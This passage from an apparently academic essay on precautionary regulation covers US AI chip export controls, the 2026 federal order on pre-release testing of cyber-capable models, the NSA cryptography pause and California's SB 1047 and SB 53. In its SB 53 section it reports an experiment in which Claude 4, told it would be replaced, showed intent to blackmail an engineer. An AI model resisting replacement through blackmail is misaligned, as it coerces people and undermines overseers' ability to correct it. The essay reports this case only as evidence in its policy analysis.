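| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Licence presumptively refused until January 2026, then case by case |
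| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | Same as the H200 |

A performance threshold is easy to check and does not depend on the buyer's intentions, so it applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a shopping website.

### Who had to prove what

The bureau adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that officials would refuse unless the exporter persuaded them otherwise. But it judged applications to send chipmaking equipment to factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case.

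Earlier controls on Americans who helped weapons programmes generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use. The bureau argued that this no longer worked, because China deliberately mixes civilian research with its defence industry and outsiders cannot tell which products are for military use. It therefore required a licence for work on advanced chips "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined". This is strong precaution, because uncertainty about the end use, which had previously protected the seller, now counted against the sale. It resembles the reversal that Stern and Wiener found in the American demand that Iraq prove it had no weapons. An exporter can document a customer's current business but can hardly prove that a chip will never be used for military work.

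Officials alleged that China was already using advanced computing to plan military operations, design weapons and watch its citizens. Their most specific example was two supercomputers that China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American components, and that American officials believed had a role in work on nuclear explosives. But the university had been blacklisted since 2015, while the new rule covered every buyer in China. For AI chips in general, officials feared a future harm, that China would be better armed in some later conflict.

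### A legal route without a benefit test

Congress exempted export rules from the ordinary procedure for regulations. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, part of a 2018 law, the Bureau of Industry and Security need not publish a proposal and consider comments first, and companies cannot use the usual route to challenge a rule in court as unreasonable. *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, from an earlier export law, contained a similar exemption but also stated Congress's intent that the public normally be able to comment on draft controls. A separate procedure for emerging technologies still includes a comment period. The bureau declined to use it in 2022, citing urgency, and invited comments once the rule was in force.

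Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. It excludes rules about military and foreign affairs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that exclusion in one sentence. But the exclusion does not cover rules on the export of "non-defense articles and services". Chips that cloud companies buy by the thousand look like non-defense goods, so the order should have been harder to avoid. The bureau could have argued that chips controlled for their military uses are different, but it published no such argument.

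In their published estimate, US officials expected the chip export rule to bring 1,700 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 830 hours of paperwork. They gave no figure for lost sales or for how much the rule would slow the Chinese military.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Close allies would have bought chips almost freely, and most other countries would have faced limits. The rule would also have controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump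 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements survived. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance clarifying that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences, as they had since 2023.

The same administration was at first stricter about China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 chip now needed a licence, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. The 2022 rule lets officials notify a single company, so they could stop a product line without publishing anything. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump in July, and within days the company announced that it expected licences. Becher calls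 the reversal quiet in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the permitted sales. Lawyers questioned the deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold. It is only just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, which the bureau named as an example alongside the H200, so officials seem to have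 chosen the products before setting the limit.

The exporter still had to satisfy a list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China must not exceed half of those to American users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

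The relaxation covered only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from a foreign factory to China still faced a presumption of denial. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), routing chips through the United States let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, which replaced the awkward revenue share with an ordinary import duty.

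This time the bureau classified its rule as "significant" under Executive Order 12866, which requires review by the White House budget office. But the published text estimates only the added paperwork, at 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours. The bureau also claimed exemption from the order requiring ten repeals for each new rule, because the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. It had also cited national security when it closed the market in 2022. The rule contains no finding that the military risk had fallen.

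AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. American reluctance does not seem to have been the main cause of the slow sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing had its own import licences, and by August it had let in only limited deliveries for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

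### November 2026

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, in part because of personal ties to the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The resignation lasted 11 days, during which the United States tightened its policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in a foreign data centre. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90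 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because officials judged them less dangerous. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

The officials justified these controls by writing that computing power on this scale could help China develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation. Applications are reviewed case by case, so the rule is less strict than the 2022 one, though it covers far more places.

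The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that calls the rule "long-awaited" and also a sign of the Huang affair's influence. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of disclosing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

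Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 family to China, although it still has American permission. It had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. As of early December 2026, the law is looser than in 2022 on chips going into China but tighter on Chinese use of chips elsewhere, and Nvidia has given up a trade that it spent years lobbying for.

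### Do the controls work, and what do they cost?

Supporters of the controls see computing power as a bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, China cannot yet make enough of them, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain. Chips are also easier to count and stop at a border than software. Supporters also point out that Washington can approve a sale next year if it refuses one now, but cannot recall chips that are already in Chinese data centres.

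Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against the controls for years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that to concede the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". On this view, sales to China pay for American research, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software stay dependent on it, and a ban gives the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. This is a version of Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, since restriction could also lead to a worst case that is hard to reverse, in which China's chip industry no longer depends on foreign technology.

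Events in 2026 do not fully support either side. Washington allowed chip sales to China again, but Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own producers. The renewed permission therefore did not restore the Chinese dependence on Nvidia that the industry had hoped for. It also did not produce the flood of chips that opponents had feared, at least by the time Nvidia stopped.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The median estimate was 140,000, more than the entire H200 allowance reported for ByteDance or Tencent. The wide range shows how little is known about smuggling, the controls' main weakness. A figure near the middle would mean that the controls slowed Chinese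 developers and raised their costs but did not cut off their supply.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by more than the market could explain, a total loss of $130 billion, and their profits and employment fell afterwards. They also tended to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The estimate covers American export controls in general, not just the AI chip rules, and a one-time fall in share prices is not a yearly cost. A benefit test would need to compare this kind of figure with an estimate of the military harm avoided, and the bureau has published neither.

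### The coalition, and a company with access

James Q. Wilson's scheme predicts that a rule with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits will usually fail. The 2022 rule cost a few chip companies a great deal and offered everyone else a little more security, yet it took effect without a vote or much delay. Its advocates worked in the government's security agencies and the law let them act alone, so they did not have to mobilise the public.

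In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, whose sponsors included the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The act would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported it, and they had a commercial reason to, since they buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress dropped it from the final bill that December. The January 2026 rule's conditions on American orders and factory capacity give these customers some of what the act would have given them.

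The technical case for controls changed little between 2022 and 2025, but the politics did change. Nvidia adapted its products to each new limit under Biden, but under Trump, Huang could appeal to the president, and the H20 restriction lasted three months. Supporters of the sales, including the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that they would keep China reliant on American technology, so both sides were now making national security arguments. Such arguments had quickly produced strict rules, but they did not determine which side would win once a powerful company could make them too.

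The exemptions let a government impose a control without showing that its benefits exceed its costs, and also lift the control, or attach a price to it, without showing that the danger has passed. Republicans in Congress objected to the China sales but had little formal control over them. By November 2026 they were negotiating for testimony from Huang, and CBS News' *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress* reports that they also wanted to hear from the Commerce Secretary. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) noted that they were also debating the next defence bill, which gave them another chance to legislate.

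### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers companies installing a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

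China's draft rules mirror the American controls, with each country restricting exports of what it thinks the other lacks. American officials extended their controls to remote access a month after the draft, but Chinese officials left it out, which lets Chinese companies go on selling AI services abroad. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In both countries, exporters bear the burden of a rule while it is still being debated.

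### The four coding questions

| Question | October 2022 restriction | January 2026 relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Early. Officials alleged some military use of supercomputers, but restricted AI chips for what they might make possible | Officials loosened the control without finding that the risk had fallen |
| How stringent? | Prior approval, close to a ban because officials presumed refusal | Prior approval, case by case, with a 25 percent tariff |
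| Who bears the burden of proof? | The exporter | The exporter, who must certify a list of conditions but no longer faces a presumption of refusal |
| Was there a benefit test? | No. The bureau claimed an exclusion from Executive Order 12866 | Required on paper, but the bureau published only paperwork costs |

The 2022 restriction counts as strongly precautionary. The 2026 relaxation is mixed, because officials traded off security against commerce without publishing a comparison of the two. Like the 2022 restriction, the remote-access rule of November 2026 acts early and requires exporters to get prior approval, but it carries no presumption of refusal.

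## The US order on AI models that find software flaws

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI safety order. That order, from October 2023, had required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but it did not let officials block a release. After the revocation, the AI company Anthropic built a model that was very good at breaking into computers. Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one inviting developers to let the government test their models before release.

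The chip controls showed that officials can adopt a strict rule on security grounds without an alarming event first. With AI models that find software flaws, officials had both a security rationale and an alarming event, but the order they issued was voluntary.

### Mythos Preview and the comparison with drugs

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, and instead gave access to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into a single attack. MeriTalk's *White House weighs safety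 reviews for frontier AI models* reported that Anthropic gave these abilities as its reason for limiting access.

OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and also restricted it to selected users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an urgent meeting about what Mythos could do to the financial system.

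On May 6 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Rules like those for medicines would have required developers to prove their models safe and get approval before release, which is a strong form of precaution. No version of the order that became public went that far.

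### Testing at CAISI

The government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly sets technical standards. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to submit models to CAISI for national security tests before public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed up in May 2026, so most major American developers had agreed to testing before Trump signed the order.

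CAISI was small for this job. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million in total funding since 2024, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits the figures to Federal News Network. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

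Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch him sign the order. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in flight. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser who still had influence with the president, telephoned Trump that morning. One official said that Sacks had "derailed it" without anybody else knowing about the call. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China.

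The two law professors thought this fear was out of proportion to the leaked draft, which was already voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing. They conceded that its 90-day window for government access would make companies that took part ship later than those that didn't, and that a classified test could let officials favor some companies over others. They still thought the security gain was worth these drawbacks, and they warned that without an agreed process the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

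### How the order works

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own defences. It gave security agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems, and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

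Section 3 of the order deals with new models and gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyberattack and related skills. They also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
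3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next. The order describes their early access as a way to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to its trusted partners, and the public might wait longer. A developer that wants its partners to have a model on October 1 could ask for a decision in August and open the model to government testers on September 1. If the testers found something alarming on September 20, the order would give them no power to delay the partners' access.

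Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, as quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a partisan outlet. That overstates the clause, which stops officials from using this section as authority for licensing but does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a later president from writing a different order.

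Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can decline to share a model early but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. The agency can test any model on sale without its maker's cooperation. A developer that disagrees with a designation also has little basis for challenging it. The record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

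The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run the process, and the head of CAISI's parent institute advises on it through the Commerce Secretary. CSIS's analysts doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers were already sharing models with CAISI. They saw it as extending existing practice to more agencies. But the order did move the power to classify a model from a standards body to an intelligence agency, and the NSA was to use that power in ways that people outside the government could not easily follow.

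### Who wanted it stricter, and who did not

The administration was divided. Bessent's camp took the danger from frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed, and some officials wanted the testing to be mandatory. They had allies in the populist wing of Trump's own movement. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, and more than 60 others on the pro-Trump right asked the president to require tests of advanced models. They distrusted Silicon Valley more than they feared regulation. Polls showed that most Americans wanted the federal government to regulate AI even if that slowed its development.

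Sacks and Ryan Baasch led the other side, with support from technology executives. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the two men pushed for the clause against licensing. Baasch did so while serving as deputy to Hassett, the National Economic Council director, who had floated a drug-style approval system. Sacks also secured the shorter window, kept the framework voluntary and got agreement that it would apply only to advanced models.

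The leaked draft was also voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing, so Sacks's side had either won those points before May 21 or never been in danger of losing them. CSIS found that the only notable difference between the draft and the signed order was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. Axios described the cancelled version as having stricter requirements, but apart from the longer window, the leaked text does not support this. A few weeks of lobbying and a phone call to the president therefore shortened a voluntary window by 60 days.

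The companies resisted and mostly won, even though Bannon's group had begun to rouse the public. This is close to what James Q. Wilson's scheme predicts for a rule that costs a few companies a lot and makes everybody slightly safer. Both sides also appealed to national security, as in the dispute over selling chips to China. Supporters of testing worried about hackers, and opponents worried about losing to China.

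### Did Mythos cause the change?

Commentators generally think Mythos prompted the order. *The Vetting*, a newsletter essay by thesynthesisai, says that the administration was rebuilding what it had abolished because "the threat model changed", and that Mythos changed it. CSIS's analysts also trace the order to Mythos. Both infer the motive from the sequence of events.

Officials said less about Mythos's role in the order. In an interview about a month after Anthropic's announcement, Hassett spoke of "future AIs that also potentially create vulnerabilities", and "also" implies that he had an existing model in mind. Bessent and Powell's meeting with the banks was explicitly about Mythos, but the order does not mention the model. Its purpose section refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI.

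The order's scope is better evidence. Its tests measure only cyber capability, although CAISI's agreements cover national security risks generally and other experts worry at least as much about biological weapons. If officials had simply become more cautious about AI, they would probably have written a broader order. The White House did not address loss of control until a separate accord in September.

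The government was testing models by agreement before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos does not fully explain the order. The midterm elections were approaching, and Bannon's group would have been hostile to AI companies anyway. OpenAI's similar model appeared almost immediately, so some other release would probably have forced a decision within months. Mythos very likely determined when the order came and which danger it addressed, but it had much less influence on how strict the order was. CSIS concluded that worries about the model did "very little" to change the administration's approach.

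The alarm was also unusual because nobody had been hurt. The company that raised it had already restricted access to the model, which took some pressure off the government.

In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that such hacking abilities would soon be widely available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. The agencies were predicting harm, and they cited no particular secret intelligence to support the prediction.

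### A framework that nobody outside can read

The 60 days ran out at the start of August. On August 4 the White House reviewed a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and said it would not publish the final version (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers, who had to guess whether the rules would apply to them, were unhappy.

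There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a published list of dangerous skills would help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because knowing how officials choose trusted partners would not help a company attack a bank.

By October, Adam Conner was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order's text contradicts that label, but a large developer may find it hard to refuse, because the same government buys its products, controls its chip exports and can help or hinder it in Washington. VandeHei (2026) gives some evidence for this in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reports that the NSA has been examining unreleased models and that several were "rejected or pulled back", and he compares the process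 to a secret regulatory regime. His account relies on unnamed insiders and doesn't establish whether a company that refused would have suffered for it.

### The pause in cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA went beyond testing finished models and asked companies to pause a line of research. AI models had begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. VandeHei reports that the companies told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected, and that the administration then asked for the pause.

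The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. A Reuters story carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added that Google had stopped too. Its sources said that Google's research came to a near standstill in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering further rules:

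- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The agency would see any significant code-breaking result first.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. If binding, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

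The companies' public account had a different emphasis. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards on their models, but announced no pause.

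They also cited an argument against one. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. The day before, she had written in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that governments should distinguish between careful disclosure and slower discovery. She supports telling the authorities first and giving them time to repair systems. But people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give everyone less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,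 which gives her a commercial interest in the field.

The case for a pause depends on how far behind foreign researchers are and how quickly banks and governments change their systems during it, and outsiders can't check either. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause of this length uses up most of the lead. Every weakness that becomes known before banks and governments have changed their systems puts those systems at risk, so a delay is valuable if they are changing them quickly. But that work normally takes years, and a pause of a few months covers only a small part of it.

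The NSA has its own interest in seeing every discovery first, because a code-breaking agency gains from knowing about flaws that nobody else has found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nonetheless said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. OpenAI thus deferred to the government on the pause in the same week that it endorsed an argument against slowing research.

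### The four coding questions

| Question | June 2026 order | Cryptography pause, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Early. It followed a demonstration by a developer, and the order cites no attack | Early. The companies and the government both said there was no immediate threat to the public |
| How stringent? | Voluntary promise. Developers may share models for up to 30 days | Voluntary on paper, but three leading developers reportedly stopped the work |
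| Who bears the burden of proof? | Neither side. The NSA decides which models are covered, but a designation blocks nothing | In practice the companies, which are waiting for the NSA |
| Was there a benefit test? | No. Executive Order 12866 applies to agency regulations, and this was a presidential order | None that anyone has published |

The order is early but not strict. Like a precautionary rule, it came before any established harm and without a benefit test, but it restricts nobody, so it is best classed with voluntary promises. The cryptography pause is harder to classify. If the NSA's proposals become binding, they will amount to prior approval for a whole field of research, and the pause will look like the first stage of a strongly precautionary rule. Until then, it is a request that three companies have reportedly accepted.

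## California's bills on catastrophic AI risk

Neither Biden's order nor Trump's gave federal officials the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. California legislators tried to restrict such releases by passing Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Its author was the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener (not the law professor Jonathan Wiener, who studied precaution in Europe and the United States). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill from the same senator, Senate Bill 53. The author, the governor and the feared harm were the same, so the difference in outcome probably has to do with what the bills required.

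### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, publish a safety plan, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the risk of such a harm was "unreasonable", it could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the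 rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the same computing threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally. The law sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk complies if it describes its approach honestly and follows it. The company can loosen its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

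| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by an AI acting largely alone; harms of similar gravity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving weapons, an AI's unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or its escape from control |
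| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in testing |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

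SB 1047's fines for a model that cost $200 million to train would have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company in the bill's top tier. But SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only if a violation led to injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows fines for violations that cause no harm, such as filing a report late.

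SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop violating the law before anybody got hurt. That power was the greater loss in SB 53, which provides only for fines and whose penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers that train frontier models must still report incidents, but face no fine under that clause if they fail to.

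Senator Wiener's second bill also lost provisions in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what legislators removed to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million and whistleblower protection for contractors. At least one change broadened the bill, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments on whistleblowers. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on older, more general labour law.

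### Why Newsom vetoed the first bill

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in high-risk settings. He also wrote that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

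Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's targets applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, adds a revenue test that leaves out more developers, and takes no account of where a model is used. The experts he appointed after the veto had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Business groups quoted that warning in their letter against SB 53 before Newsom signed the bill.

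Newsom most likely changed his mind because SB 53 restricted companies much less than the earlier bill. Evidence of danger had also grown between the two bills. By September 2025 the committee's analysts could cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4, told that an engineer was about to replace it, showed an intent to blackmail him. But stronger evidence of danger is normally a reason for a stricter law. Signing SB 53 is consistent with what Newsom wrote about evidence if a mild rule needs less evidence, as in the European Commission's idea of proportionate measures. He didn't say how much evidence a ban on dangerous releases would need.

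### Does the evidence have to come first?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend principles for regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. It also advised them to require AI companies to share what they know, including their internal research, citing the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

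In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the demand for strong evidence before regulation, arguing that the existing evidence is biased because companies decide what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Governments that wait for evidence before requiring transparency may never get that evidence.

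Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Food law has both, in ingredient bans and nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules now. This is a good argument for disclosure and incident reports, which are a small burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary and which reveal facts that only companies have. It is a weaker argument for the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom rejected, since a shutdown switch and a ban on risky releases produce little evidence. Audits do produce evidence, so their removal from SB 53 is hard to justify on scientific grounds.

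Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They print a passage from a letter against SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and challenge readers to tell them apart. The passages do sound alike, but both historical examples involve dangers that were real. People also ask for more evidence when a danger is not real, as critics of Europe's beef hormone ban did.

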